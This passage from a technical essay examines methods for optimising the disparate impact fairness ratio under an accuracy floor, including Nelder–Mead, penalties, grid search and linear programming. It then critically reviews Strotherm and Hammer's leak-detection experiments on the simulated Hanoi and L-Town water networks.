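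The direction of the steps also matters, because each one raises a threshold. On a plateau, if ties leave the order of the points unchanged, the reflected point lowers the threshold that belongs to the last point and raises all the others. So 32 of the 33 thresholds on the larger network would never go below their starting values. If a sensor's threshold starts above every residual that sensor has produced, raising it further changes nothing, and the search might never bring that sensor into use.

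A practical remedy is to measure each threshold by the share of past residuals that exceed it. A step of 0.05 then changes that sensor's vote at 5% of the recorded times, whatever units the residuals are in. Restarting the search from its best point with a new, large simplex also helps, and Gao and Han note that such restarts can improve results in high dimensions. Like the wide window used earlier to estimate a slope from a sample, the simplex has to span enough scores for the decisions to change.

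### What theory guarantees

Nelder–Mead has weak convergence guarantees, even for smooth functions. Lagarias and colleagues proved that it finds the minimum of any strictly convex function of one variable whose values rise without limit in both directions. For two variables, they proved only that the simplex shrinks to zero size and that the values at its corners converge to the same number. They also say that the method does not generally converge to a minimiser of a non-convex function, and that the main mystery is why it works so well in practice.

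In two dimensions, it can fail even on a strictly convex function. McKinnon (1998), in *Convergence of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method to a Nonstationary Point*, gives this example:

f(x, y) = 6x² + y + y² for x ≥ 0, and 360x² + y + y² for x < 0.

The minimum of f is −0.25, at x = 0 and y = −0.5. The search starts with a triangle whose corners are (0, 0), (1, 1) and roughly (0.843, −0.593), where f is 0, 8 and 4.02. Reflecting the worst corner, (1, 1), gives (−0.157, −1.593), where f is 9.81, so the method contracts to (0.711, 0.352), where f is 3.51. Every later round also ends in a contraction. The best corner stays at (0, 0) while the other two move towards it and the triangle flattens. The search converges to (0, 0), although f has a slope of 1 in the y direction there and decreasing y slightly would lower f.

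This failure requires a carefully chosen starting triangle, and McKinnon proves that it can't occur for functions somewhat smoother than this one. But he also cites tests by Virginia Torczon and John Dennis in which the method often failed on smooth functions with as few as eight variables.

Later work has extended the theory without removing its main restriction. *The Nelder–Mead Simplex Algorithm Is Sixty Years Old* (2024) proves that the function values at the simplex's corners converge to the same number for any convex function of two variables that is bounded below, strictly convex or not. It also lists examples in which the simplex never shrinks to a point or the corner values approach different limits. Lagarias, Poonen and Wright (2011), in *Convergence of the restricted Nelder-Mead algorithm in two dimensions*, prove convergence to the minimum, but only for a version without expansion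 steps and for smooth functions of two variables with strictly positive curvature. Price, Coope and Byatt (2002), in *A convergent variant of the Nelder-Mead algorithm*, changed the method to make convergence provable and report that the new version works well in practice.

Results that depend on convexity or smoothness don't apply to DI, which is neither convex nor continuous. People often recommend Nelder–Mead for functions with jumps, but that advice is based on experience. For any function, the best point Nelder–Mead has found never gets worse, so the search always returns a point at least as good as the one it started from.

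### More thresholds

Gao and Han partly explain why the method slows down as d grows. For a class of strongly curved convex functions, they show that each expansion or contraction lowers the sum of the corner values by at least (d − 1)/(2d²) times a quantity that depends on the size of the simplex. This factor falls from 0.11 at d = 3 to 0.015 at d = 33. They also found that when d is large, most rounds of the standard version are plain reflections, which the bound doesn't cover.

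In their tests, the standard version took 1,228 evaluations to minimise a sum of squares with 10 variables and 38,161 with 30, starting with every variable at 1. The adaptive version took 898 and 4,072. On a harder test function with 36 variables and a minimum of 0, the standard version stopped at 52, and a million evaluations with a stricter stopping rule brought it down to 51. The adaptive version got within 0.00000002 of the minimum, but needed 119,135 evaluations. With three variables the standard version was usually quicker, so the choice of coefficients probably matters little on the small water network and a lot on the larger one.

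All of these are smooth functions. A step function with 33 thresholds is likely to be harder, and each evaluation requires running the detector on all the training data. A neural network with 10,000 weights would need 10,001 evaluations just to set up the first simplex.

### A barrier or a penalty for the accuracy floor

Nelder–Mead has no built-in way to handle a constraint, so the accuracy floor has to become part of f. Strotherm and Hammer first used a logarithmic barrier:

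f = −DI − μ × log(ACC − floor).

The slack is the difference ACC − floor. As it approaches zero, the barrier term grows without limit, and at or below the floor f is treated as infinite. Nelder–Mead can handle infinite values because it only compares values of f. But at least one of the initial points must have positive slack. Otherwise f is infinite at all of them, no point is better than another, and the simplex will probably shrink to a point.

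Suppose the best known accuracy is 0.90 and the hand-tuned thresholds reach 0.86. The hand-tuned thresholds have slack only if λ is above 0.044. Starting from the most accurate thresholds gives slack for any positive λ. At λ = 0, the floor equals the best accuracy, so even those thresholds have no slack, and f is infinite everywhere unless the accuracy run missed the true optimum. The barrier therefore can't be used to find the fairest of several equally accurate classifiers, which is the only useful thing λ = 0 allows.

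The barrier also makes the search stop short of the accuracy floor. With μ = 0.05, reducing the slack from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 0.08 to f, so it helps only if DI rises by more than 0.08. In general, if DI rises by s for each unit of accuracy given up, the best slack is μ/s. If giving up 0.05 in accuracy raises DI by 0.2, s is 4 and the best slack is 0.0125. A classifier allowed to lose 0.044 in accuracy would then lose only about 0.03. Textbook barrier methods deal with this by repeating the search with ever smaller values of μ. *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features* instead fixes μ at 0.05, 0.025 or 0.04, depending on the leak size.

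That study also tries a penalty, which costs nothing as long as the classifier meets the floor:

f = −DI + μ × max(0, floor − ACC).

This version works from any starting point because f is finite everywhere and decreases as the shortfall shrinks. It also works at λ = 0. The study uses μ = 100 throughout, and this is its preferred version, partly because it leaves so little to tune.

At μ = 100, an accuracy shortfall of 0.01 adds a penalty of 1, equal to the entire range of DI. The penalty does not strictly enforce the floor, because a gain of 0.3 in DI outweighs any shortfall below 0.003. In the ten-person example with λ = 0.11, the accuracy floor is 0.801. A threshold of 0.50 meets it and gives f = −0.5. A threshold of 0.40 has an accuracy of 0.8, which falls short by 0.001, but its DI of 0.75 gives f = −0.75 + 0.1 = −0.65. Minimising f therefore favours 0.40 over 0.50, although the original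 constraint rules out 0.40.

A shortfall of 0.001 might matter to an organisation that has promised a minimum accuracy, though few others would mind it. One fix is to raise the floor inside the penalty by (1 − starting DI)/μ. If the starting point meets the raised floor, the result must meet the original one, because the penalty for a larger shortfall would exceed any possible gain in DI. With a starting DI of 0.5 and μ = 100, the floor rises by 0.005.

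A cleaner solution is to drop μ and replace f with a ranking, since Nelder–Mead only compares points. Any point that meets the accuracy floor ranks above any point that doesn't. Points that meet the floor are ranked by DI, and the rest by accuracy. The stopping rule can then use the size of the simplex alone.

### Starting points and repeated runs

The result depends so much on the starting point that a single run is weak evidence of the best achievable DI. If a search ends at a DI of 0.7, there may still be a classifier with a DI of 0.9 that meets the same accuracy floor. If several runs from different starting points agree, that is some reassurance, but it doesn't prove that no better classifier exists.

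Each value of λ also needs its own run. If a detector that always raises the alarm has an accuracy of 0.5 and the best detector has 0.88, it takes about 45 runs to cover every tolerance from the one that allows perfect fairness down to zero in steps of 0.01. If λ increases from run to run, each run can start from the previous result, because a solution for λ = 0.03 also meets the lower accuracy floor for λ = 0.04. DI on the training data then can't fall as the tolerance grows. Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer decrease λ instead. It would also help to save the accuracy and DI of every point tested in any run, and then pick the best DI for each floor from the whole list.

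In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) consider repeated training a serious obstacle for large models, whose owners may need to change the tolerance after release. They build on a method that trains a model once and then shifts the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions by an amount set by a single number t. The gap in positive rates changes in only one direction as t grows, so a binary search finds the right t in about n log n steps for n people. The same should work for the ratio, since one group's rate rises while the other's falls. Adjusting thresholds after training often loses more accuracy than building fairness into training. They therefore train the model's internal features to suit the later adjustment, and report trade-offs about as good as those of methods that retrain every time.

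### Searching thresholds on a trained model

When only a few thresholds need setting, one can test a grid of values. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a trained classifier with a separate threshold for each group, which raises the issue of disparate treatment. It sorts each group's scores once and keeps running totals of the labels, so it can look up the number of correct and incorrect decisions at any threshold. It then tests every combination of thresholds across the groups. With 3 groups, 100 thresholds each and 10,000 people, it tests a million combinations using the stored counts, whereas recounting everyone's decision for each combination would take ten billion steps.

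The toolkit lets the user choose one measure to optimise and another to limit, and neither has to be a conventional fairness measure. It should therefore be able to maximise the ratio directly while keeping accuracy above a floor. The result is guaranteed to be the best only among the combinations on the grid, and only for the data used. Because the toolkit tests a coarse grid first and then a finer one within the promising range, it could miss a narrow peak.

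The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. Delaney and colleagues compared their toolkit, OxonFair, with Microsoft's fairness toolkit, Fairlearn, on the Adult data set, limiting the gap in positive rates between racial groups. The times for OxonFair exclude the 0.6 seconds spent training the classifier.

| Groups | Time, Fairlearn | Time, OxonFair | Gap, Fairlearn | Gap, OxonFair |
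|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 s | 0.04 s | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 25.0 s | 0.07 s | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 28.4 s | 0.79 s | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 47.0 s | 42.9 s | 3.8% | 1.9% |

Accuracy was between 86.5% and 86.9% in every case. OxonFair's main advantage here is speed, and it had nearly disappeared by the fifth group.

OxonFair can also choose thresholds on data that the classifier has not trained on. In one test, a decision tree had memorised the Adult training data, so its true positive rates were perfect for every group and Fairlearn had nothing to correct. On new data, the rates differed by 8.8 percentage points with Fairlearn and 1.1 with OxonFair. The disparate impact ratio avoids this problem because it ignores labels, but an accuracy floor doesn't. A model that has memorised its training labels has a training accuracy of 1, so a floor based on that figure does little to ensure accuracy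 on new data.

A similar shortcut would work for the leak detector on the small network, which stays silent only when all three residuals are at or below their thresholds. Dividing each sensor's range into 100 steps gives a grid of a million cells. Counting a group's leak times in each cell and adding the counts cumulatively along the three directions gives the number of leak times at which the detector stays silent, and so the group's detection rate, for every combination of thresholds. The same count for times without a leak gives the false alarms, which together with the missed leaks determine the accuracy. An ordinary computer could do this in seconds and find the best combination on the grid for every λ. Nelder–Mead therefore seems to add little with only three thresholds, except as a test of the method for larger networks. With 33 thresholds, the grid would have 10⁶⁶ cells, too many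 to search this way.

### Linear and integer programming

The problem can be much easier to solve when the unknowns are each group's true and false positive rates instead of the model's parameters. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) takes this approach, starting from a trained model. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and choosing at random between two thresholds can give any pair on the line segment between them, so the reachable pairs form a convex region. Accuracy and positive rates are weighted sums of these unknowns, so finding the most accurate classifier with a limited gap in positive rates is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

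Linear programs can also optimise the ratio, because requiring a fixed minimum ratio s is a linear condition on the rates. Bisection on s then finds the highest DI that any classifier built by adjusting this model's thresholds can reach on the same data while staying above the accuracy floor. Ten linear programs determine this value to within 0.001. The solution uses group membership and may involve random decisions.

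Jiang and Dobriban tested their method on COMPAS and on census data about income. It met limits on three kinds of disparity at once, with accuracy close to the best possible. It also did better than a 2022 method by Hsu and colleagues, which uses mixed-integer programming and is slower but more general.

Mixed-integer programming can optimise the model itself without replacing hard decisions by smooth ones. It gives each person i a variable y_i that must be 0 or 1, and links it to the score by two conditions:

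score_i − t ≤ M × y_i and score_i − t ≥ −M × (1 − y_i).

M is a number larger than any possible distance between the score and the threshold t. If the score is above t, the first condition forces y_i to be 1, and if it is below t, the second forces y_i to be 0. Accuracy and positive rates are then simple sums of the y_i. For a linear classifier, the score is linear in the weights, so solvers can handle the whole problem, again with s fixed and raised step by step.

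The solver tracks the best solution so far and a limit that no solution can exceed. If it has found a DI of 0.82 and proved that nothing above 0.86 is possible, the user knows that a longer search could raise the DI by at most 0.04. Nelder–Mead provides no such limit. A limit of this kind also lets the method of Talia Gillis and colleagues rule out every linear classifier, which would matter in a lawsuit over less discriminatory alternatives.

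The drawback is that computing time can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. The leak detector would need one variable for each sensor at each time, plus one for the alarm decision at each time. With 33 sensors and 10,000 times, it would need 340,000 variables. A solver might still find a good solution, but proving that it is the best could take far too long.

### Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation

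Evolutionary search keeps a population of parameter settings, discards the worse ones and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing the rest. A spread-out population is less likely than a single simplex to get stuck on one plateau. Some versions rank settings by both accuracy and DI and keep every setting that no other beats on both, so one run produces an approximate trade-off curve instead of a single point. But a population of 50 over 100 generations takes 5,000 evaluations, and the method provides no estimate of how far its curve is from the true one.

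Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each evaluation takes a lot of computation, for example because it involves training a whole model. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict the objective's value at untested settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and tests the most promising setting. If there is a constraint, a second statistical model estimates the probability that each setting satisfies it. The method usually adjusts a few hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) and leaves the classifier's own parameters to ordinary training.

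AutoGluon's tutorial *Fair Bayesian Optimization* applies this to random forests on German credit data. It tunes three hyperparameters in 15 trials, looking for the highest accuracy while keeping the gap in positive rates between foreign workers and others to at most 0.01. According to the tutorial, the unconstrained search can get stuck among accurate but unfair models, while the constrained search concentrates on fair ones and finds a more accurate fair model.

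The published code doesn't support this conclusion. It shuffles the people before setting aside 30% of them for testing, but then matches the test predictions with the first entries in the unshuffled list of foreign workers, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two groups. It also uses the same test set to choose the model and to report the result. At best, the example shows that the search can keep a number below a limit.

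For a large model that takes hours to train, Bayesian optimisation could still be a reasonable way to optimise the exact DI ratio, with the accuracy floor as the constraint. However, it can only choose among models that ordinary training produces, so it will improve the ratio little if none of the hyperparameters affects how the model treats the groups.

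## Tests on leak detection in water networks

Strotherm and Hammer tested the exact ratio on leak detection in water networks. A water utility wants an alarm whenever a pipe leaks, and the alarm should work equally well in every part of the network. The positive decision is the alarm, which serves the households, hospitals and schools near the leak rather than an applicant. The question has some urgency in the EU because the AI Act treats critical infrastructure such as water supply as high-risk.

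### From pressure readings to an alarm

The detector raises an alarm when at least one sensor's residual exceeds that sensor's threshold. Regression models predict the pressures used to calculate the residuals, based on how pressures in the network normally relate to one another in leak-free data. A leak lowers the pressure in a way that does not fit these relationships, so the residuals grow. Training for fairness changes only the thresholds, not the regression models.

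Because a single sensor exceeding its threshold can raise an alarm, networks with more sensors have more false alarms. If each sensor wrongly exceeded its threshold 1% of the time, independently of the others, the false alarm rate would be 3% with 3 sensors and 28% with 33.

### Districts as groups

The groups are districts of the network, and a time step belongs to the district where a leak is active. This definition makes the disparate impact ratio a comparison of detection rates, as a short proof shows:

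1. A time step belongs to district k only if there is a leak in k, so everything in the group has label 1.
2. The district's positive rate is therefore its true positive rate r_k, which gives DI = min r_k / max r_k and an equal opportunity score of EO = max r_k − min r_k = max r_k × (1 − DI).

DI is 1 exactly when EO is 0, and the highest detection rate is enough to convert one score into the other. *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features* calls the two measures equivalent and mostly uses DI afterwards. However, the two measures can rank detectors differently. A detector with detection rates of 0.40 and 0.50 has a DI of 0.80 and an EO of 0.10. One with rates of 0.85 and 1.00 has a DI of 0.85 and an EO of 0.15, so it is better by DI but worse by EO.

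The proof also limits what the experiments can show about hiring or lending. In hiring and lending, each group contains people with both labels, so even a perfect classifier can fail the four-fifths rule. In leak detection, every case in a district has label 1, so a perfect detector has a DI of 1 and that conflict between accuracy and the ratio doesn't arise. If improving the ratio lowers the detector's accuracy, it does so only because some leaks look like normal fluctuations in the sensor data.

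False alarms are not assigned to a district because there is no leak to locate. They therefore do not affect DI, and only the accuracy floor limits them.

Lowering a sensor's threshold mostly helps the people in its district, much as a lower threshold for one group of applicants would help that group. This is harmless in leak detection, but a lender may not have the same option, because choosing thresholds by group would be disparate treatment. Without group thresholds, any improvement has to come from the ordinary features, which may be harder to achieve.

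### Two simulated networks

The 2023 experiments use Hanoi, a small benchmark network. The 2024 study adds L-Town, which its designers built to resemble a real system.

| | Hanoi | L-Town |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 32 | 785 |
| Pipes | 34 | 909 |
| Sensors, and so thresholds | 3 | 33 |
| Districts | 3 | 3 |
| Time between readings | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Leak diameters | 5, 10 and 15 cm | 1.9, 2.3 and 2.7 cm |
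| Places with simulated leaks | Every node | Some nodes |
| Pressure predictions | Linear regression | Graph neural network |

All the data come from simulations, because utilities release few real measurements for security reasons. Half of the time steps have a leak. Each detector learns its thresholds from 40% of the data for one leak size and is tested on the remaining 60%. The researchers chose this unusually large test share so that every district would have enough leaks for a fair comparison.

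The 2024 study compares ten fairness methods on Hanoi. They fall into four families.

| Objective | Constraint | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate minus false positive rate | Covariance with each district at most c | Smoothed with BFGS and a barrier; exact with Nelder–Mead and a barrier or a penalty |
| Accuracy | Covariance with each district at most c | The same three |
| Sum of the absolute covariances, minimised | Accuracy floor | Exact with Nelder–Mead and a barrier or a penalty |
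| DI | Accuracy floor | The same two |

When half of the time steps have a leak, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so the first two families maximise the same quantity on different scales. The scale matters only because it changes the relative weight of the barrier or penalty.

For each method, the researchers started with a value of c or λ that gave a DI of 1, if they could find one. They then loosened c or lowered λ in steps of 0.01 until the DI was no better than that of the matching baseline, which ignores fairness.

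### The hand-tuned detector

Before any training, the researchers set the thresholds by hand to get close to the highest accuracy.

| Network | Leak diameter | Accuracy | Highest detection rate | Lowest detection rate | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 5 cm | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hanoi | 10 cm | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hanoi | 15 cm | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L-Town | 1.9 cm | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
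| L-Town | 2.3 cm | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| L-Town | 2.7 cm | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Every detector fails the four-fifths standard. On the Hanoi network, increasing the leak size from 10 to 15 cm raises accuracy by 0.08 but barely improves detection in the worst-served district, where more than a third of leaks still go undetected, compared with none in another district.

The last row is the oddest, since the largest leaks on L-Town should be the easiest to detect. This is probably because setting 33 thresholds by hand is difficult. When Nelder–Mead maximised accuracy alone for the same leaks, the detector found them almost perfectly and almost equally in all districts. So most of the improvement from a DI of 0.43 came from optimising accuracy better, without a fairness objective.

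The researchers also chose the hand-tuned thresholds by looking at accuracy on the test set, then started every search on Hanoi and the accuracy search on L-Town from them. This probably makes little difference with three thresholds, but with 33 it could make the test results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

### What a ratio of 0.8 costs

On Hanoi, most methods reached a DI of about 0.8 with accuracy 0.03 to 0.06 below their baselines. The 2023 paper, which covered fewer methods, gives 0.03 to 0.05. On L-Town, the researchers ran only the exact ratio with the penalty. *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features* reports that reaching a DI of about 0.8 lowered accuracy by roughly 0.1 for the smallest leaks and 0.01 for the middle size. For the largest leaks, the baseline was already close to equal, and the fairness run raised DI by about 0.015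 with almost no loss in accuracy.

Whether these losses in accuracy are small depends on how accurate the detector was to begin with. A detector that always raises the alarm has an accuracy of 0.5. The hand-tuned detector for the smallest Hanoi leaks has an accuracy of 0.62, only 0.12 higher, so losing 0.03 to 0.06 removes a quarter to a half of its advantage.

Random alarms are a simple baseline. Suppose that whenever the hand-tuned detector would stay silent, it instead raises the alarm with probability q. A detection rate of r then becomes r + q(1 − r), and accuracy falls by q × (accuracy − 0.5). For each leak size, one can solve for the q that brings DI to 0.8.

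| Network | Leak diameter | Reported loss in accuracy | Loss with random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 5 cm | 0.03–0.06 | 0.06 |
| Hanoi | 10 cm | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hanoi | 15 cm | 0.03–0.06 | 0.17 |
| L-Town | 1.9 cm | About 0.1 | 0.11 |
| L-Town | 2.3 cm | About 0.01 | 0.13 |

The comparison is rough, because the reported losses are relative to the accuracy-optimised baselines and the Hanoi range covers all three leak sizes together. Still, it shows fairly clearly that the trained thresholds are far better than random alarms for medium and large leaks. For the smallest leaks on either network, they may not be much better than random, and a DI of 0.8 is weak evidence that the worst-served district has gained anything useful.

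On average, the higher ratios on Hanoi came both from detecting fewer leaks in the best-served district and from detecting more in the worst-served one. Some methods raised the average detection rate in all three districts, but if accuracy fell at the same time, false alarms must have increased. With balanced data, a rise of 0.05 in the overall detection rate and a fall of 0.04 in accuracy imply a rise of 0.13 in the false alarm rate. The researchers write that utilities want to find as many leaks as possible without false positives, so the extra false alarms are a drawback that DI doesn't reflect.

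They also observe that, on average, DI increased more than accuracy decreased. I would not put much weight on this, because the averages depend on the range of c or λ values tested, and a point of DI is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. For the smallest Hanoi leaks, even a permanent alarm would raise DI (by 0.42) more than it would lower accuracy (by 0.12).

The gain of 0.015 on the largest L-Town leaks may be noise. Readings taken five minutes apart during the same leak are nearly identical, so the effective sample size in a district is closer to the number of simulated leaks than to the number of time steps. If a district had 100 separate leaks and a detection rate of 0.97, the sampling error would be about 0.017, which is larger than the gain.

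### Why the covariance bound was hard to control

In both papers, the methods with an accuracy floor allowed gradual trade-offs between accuracy and DI. With the covariance methods, tightening the bound c often made the result jump to a DI of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.5, the same scores as a classifier that always reports a leak.

Strotherm and Hammer attribute the permanent alarms to the barrier, which is infinite when any covariance falls outside the range from −c to c. When c is too small, no useful detector is allowed. The search then ends at a permanent alarm, which is always allowed because its output never changes and so has zero covariance with every district. The accuracy floor can't exclude every useful detector, because the accuracy-optimised thresholds already attain the best known accuracy and λ only sets how far below it the search may go.

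This explanation is right as far as it goes, but the covariance itself is also a problem. Each leak belongs to exactly one district, so the three covariances add up to the covariance between the alarm and the true label. With balanced data, that equals (accuracy − 0.5)/2. If none of the three may exceed c, their sum may not exceed 3c, and therefore

accuracy ≤ 0.5 + 6c.

The bound c, which is meant to control fairness, also limits accuracy. Even if the detection rates are equal, accuracy can be at most 0.80 at c = 0.05, 0.68 at c = 0.03, and 0.56 at c = 0.01. Each 0.01 decrease in c lowers this ceiling by 0.06, whereas a 0.01 change in λ moves the accuracy floor by less than 0.01.

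Very few useful values of c remain. For a detector with an accuracy of 0.88, no false alarms, and a detection rate of 1 in the best of three equally large districts, the highest covariance is about 0.10, so a larger bound has no effect. Any bound below about 0.064 forces accuracy below 0.88. In steps of 0.01, the sweep includes about four values of c between these two points, compared with more than forty values of λ between a permanent alarm and the best accuracy. Smaller steps would have given more useful values of c but would not have changed the ceiling.

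Swapping the roles of covariance and accuracy fixes the control problem and creates another. The third family minimises the sum of the absolute covariances under an accuracy floor. As long as every district's detection rate is at least as high as the overall alarm rate, all the covariances are positive or zero, and their sum is again (accuracy − 0.5)/2. Consider two detectors without false alarms on three equally large districts:

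| Detection rates | Accuracy | Sum of absolute covariances | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.175 | 1.0 |
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.175 | 0.4 |

The objective is the same for both, so minimising it does not favour the fair one. The search can only lower the sum by making the detector less accurate, until some district's detection rate drops below the alarm rate. This applies to the hand-tuned detector for 15 cm leaks on Hanoi, because its lowest detection rate is 0.64 and its overall alarm rate can't be above 0.62, whatever its false alarm rate.

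The 2024 study nevertheless found that this family responded to λ much as the DI family did. Lower accuracy on this task probably tends to mean more alarms, which bring the detection rates closer together as a side effect.

### Why the penalty version came out ahead

*Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features* names the exact ratio with a penalty as the best of the ten methods because it gave the best results on Hanoi and is easy to tune.

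The conclusion about convenience is easy to accept, but the one about results is harder to judge because the main text doesn't define "best" with a numerical measure, such as the highest DI at a given accuracy or the area under the trade-off curve. The plots show only selected methods, and their error bars show the range over different values of c or λ, not how much the results would vary with new data or a different starting point.

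### Starting the search on L-Town

On L-Town, fairness runs that started from the hand-tuned thresholds did poorly. Lowering λ should have brought the results closer to the accuracy-optimised baseline, but they ended up worse than it.

The penalty explains much of this. Suppose the best accuracy for the largest leaks is 0.95 and λ is 0.01, so the floor is about 0.94. The hand-tuned detector's accuracy of 0.85 is 0.09 below the floor, which adds 9 to an objective where DI can contribute at most 1. The fairness run therefore has to repeat the whole accuracy search before DI matters much, in 33 dimensions, where Nelder–Mead easily gets stuck. A run that starts from the accuracy-optimised thresholds skips this search because its penalty is zero from the beginning, so it can improve the ratio right away.

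Even then, training didn't always find the best solution. A few of the L-Town results lie above the curve formed by the others, with both better accuracy and a better ratio. The researchers take this as a sign that a better trade-off curve may exist. A detector that meets a strict accuracy floor also meets every looser one. So, at least on the training data, a run with a larger λ, and therefore a looser floor, missed a better solution if it ended with a lower DI than a stricter run.

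### Objective or optimiser?

The 2023 paper can't show why its DI method gave finer control than its covariance methods. The covariance methods used a smoothed detector, BFGS and a limit on unfairness, while the DI method used the exact detector, Nelder–Mead and a limit on accuracy. Any of these differences could have produced the finer control.

The 2024 study separates most of them by running the covariance methods on the exact detector with Nelder–Mead as well. Three comparisons are useful:

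- **Smoothed against exact, with the same objective and covariance bound.** The best method in the first family was an exact one with Nelder–Mead and a barrier. This is the cleanest evidence for searching without gradients, but it comes from a network with three thresholds and a smoothed detector with known errors. The steepness of the sigmoids and the alarm level were also the same in every run, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.
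- **Covariance bound against accuracy floor, both with Nelder–Mead.** Some of the exact covariance methods also allowed gradual trade-offs, so the abrupt jumps were partly due to the smoothed versions. The accuracy floor was still the more reliable way to get fine control.
- **Covariance against DI as the objective, both with Nelder–Mead and an accuracy floor.** The two behaved similarly as λ changed, which suggests that the fine control comes from the floor and not from using the exact ratio. Strotherm and Hammer had predicted as much at the end of the 2023 paper, where they proposed swapping the covariance and the loss for this reason.

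I think the evidence for the accuracy floor is quite good, especially since the ceiling on accuracy explains why the alternative does worse. The evidence for the exact ratio is weaker. The closest alternative to it was a covariance that often can't distinguish fair detectors from unfair ones, and nobody tested a smoothed ratio with BFGS, which would have been the strongest competitor. The researchers tested only the best method from Hanoi on the larger L-Town network, so they didn't compare the exact ratio with anything there.

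### From simulated leaks to a real utility

The simulations simplify the task in ways that matter for both accuracy and fairness. A utility doesn't know the size of a leak in advance, so it needs one set of thresholds for all sizes, but Strotherm and Hammer train a separate set for each. The definition of the groups also assumes that only one district has a leak at a time. Strotherm and Hammer do not specify whether the training and test data contain different hours of the same simulated leaks. If they do, the test results are weak evidence of how well the method detects leaks in new places.

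The share of time that leaks are active may be the largest difference. If leaks are active only 5% of the time, a detector that finds 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 10% has an accuracy of 0.895, below the 0.95 of a detector that never raises an alarm. The accuracy floor then has the same weakness as in the bank marketing data, where positives are also rare.

Three districts are also a coarse division. The researchers grouped the nodes so that the methods would scale to larger networks, but the average district in L-Town has about 260 nodes. If the detector misses every leak on one street, the district's rate hardly changes. Drawing the boundaries differently could raise or lower DI even if the detector stayed the same. If every node were its own group, a single node whose leaks all went undetected would bring DI to 0. Neither extreme seems right, and a utility would do better to base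 the groups on relevant differences, such as income or the presence of hospitals.

One of the journal's reviewers asked whether fairness here referred to the number of sensors, the detection process or an ethical principle. Adding sensors is a remedy that the experiments did not test. If leaks in one district barely affect any sensor, no choice of thresholds can detect them without many false alarms. An extra sensor could raise both the detection rate there and the overall accuracy. The trade-off curves show the best results found with the existing sensors and this detector, so they may overstate how much accuracy a utility must give up for fairness if it can move or add sensors.

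### The published peer reviews

PeerJ's *Review History* (2024) shows that the journal first rejected the extended study because of its similarity to the 2023 paper. The researchers appealed, pointing out that PeerJ had invited an extended version and that their introduction listed the differences. The appeal succeeded, and the journal accepted a revised version in August 2024.

Two of the four reviewers asked for comparisons with the state of the art. One of them cited the paper that the study extends as an example of missing related work. Another reviewer recommended a second case study outside water networks, such as hate speech detection. The published version includes no comparison with an outside method and no task outside water networks, and in the final round one reviewer described the earlier concerns as only "partially addressed".

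The reviewers' most important request was for comparisons with outside methods. This would have been easy to meet on the Hanoi network, where a grid search over the three thresholds would have shown how far each of the ten methods fell short of the best result. On L-Town, the natural comparison would have been a smoothed ratio trained with BFGS from the same starting point.

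## What a high ratio does and does not show

Comparisons of that kind would show which method reaches the highest ratio, but not whether a classifier with a higher ratio treats groups more fairly. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. When the groups' positive rates become more equal, the worse-off group gains.
2. The ratio measured on the available data also holds for the people the classifier will meet later.
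3. A classifier that never takes group membership as an input doesn't treat people differently because of it.
4. Whoever reports the ratio computes it on representative data.

Each of these can fail while the ratio stays high.

### Equal rates at a different level

The ratio does not depend on the level of the rates it compares, so for the ten people a DI of 1 can mean accepting 80% of each group or 20%. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found large shifts in this level in real data across eight evaluations in areas such as lending, law school and criminal justice. In each evaluation, Narla trained ordinary classifiers, none of which had DI as its training objective, and then applied post-processing, which leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group to bring the positive rates together.

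One data set contains loans from the online lender Lending Club, with borrowers grouped by income quartile. The classifier predicts default, so a 1 marks the undesired outcome. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default 2.778 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quartile as for those in the highest, although they defaulted only 1.44 times as often. Afterwards the ratio was 0.973, close to parity, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, twice the 20% who actually defaulted.

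If a lender turned down everyone the model flagged, DI, calculated from approval rates, would hardly have changed. The published ratio and difference suggest that the model at first flagged about 3.8% of the lowest quartile and 1.4% of the highest, which gives approval rates of 96.2% and 98.6% and a ratio of 0.98. Afterwards, with about 60% approved in every quartile and a remaining gap of up to 1.8 percentage points, the ratio would be about 0.97. The lender would refuse ten times as many people in the lowest quartile with no improvement in DI.

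In the law school data, the model predicts who will pass the bar exam. The ratio of the minority's predicted pass rate to the majority's rose from 0.643 to 0.957, and the gap between the two rates shrank from 0.351 to 0.030. If these figures describe the same classifier, the majority's predicted pass rate fell from about 98% to 70%, while the minority's rose only from 63% to 67%. Most of the improvement would then have come from predicting failure for more of the majority.

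The fairness constraint may not be the main cause of these shifts. The original models used a preset threshold, whereas the adjusted ones used thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels. When 20% of borrowers default, maximising balanced accuracy favours flagging anyone whose probability of default is above 20%, even without the constraint. Narla acknowledges this and notes that separating the two effects would require a run with the new objective but no constraint, which the study did not include.

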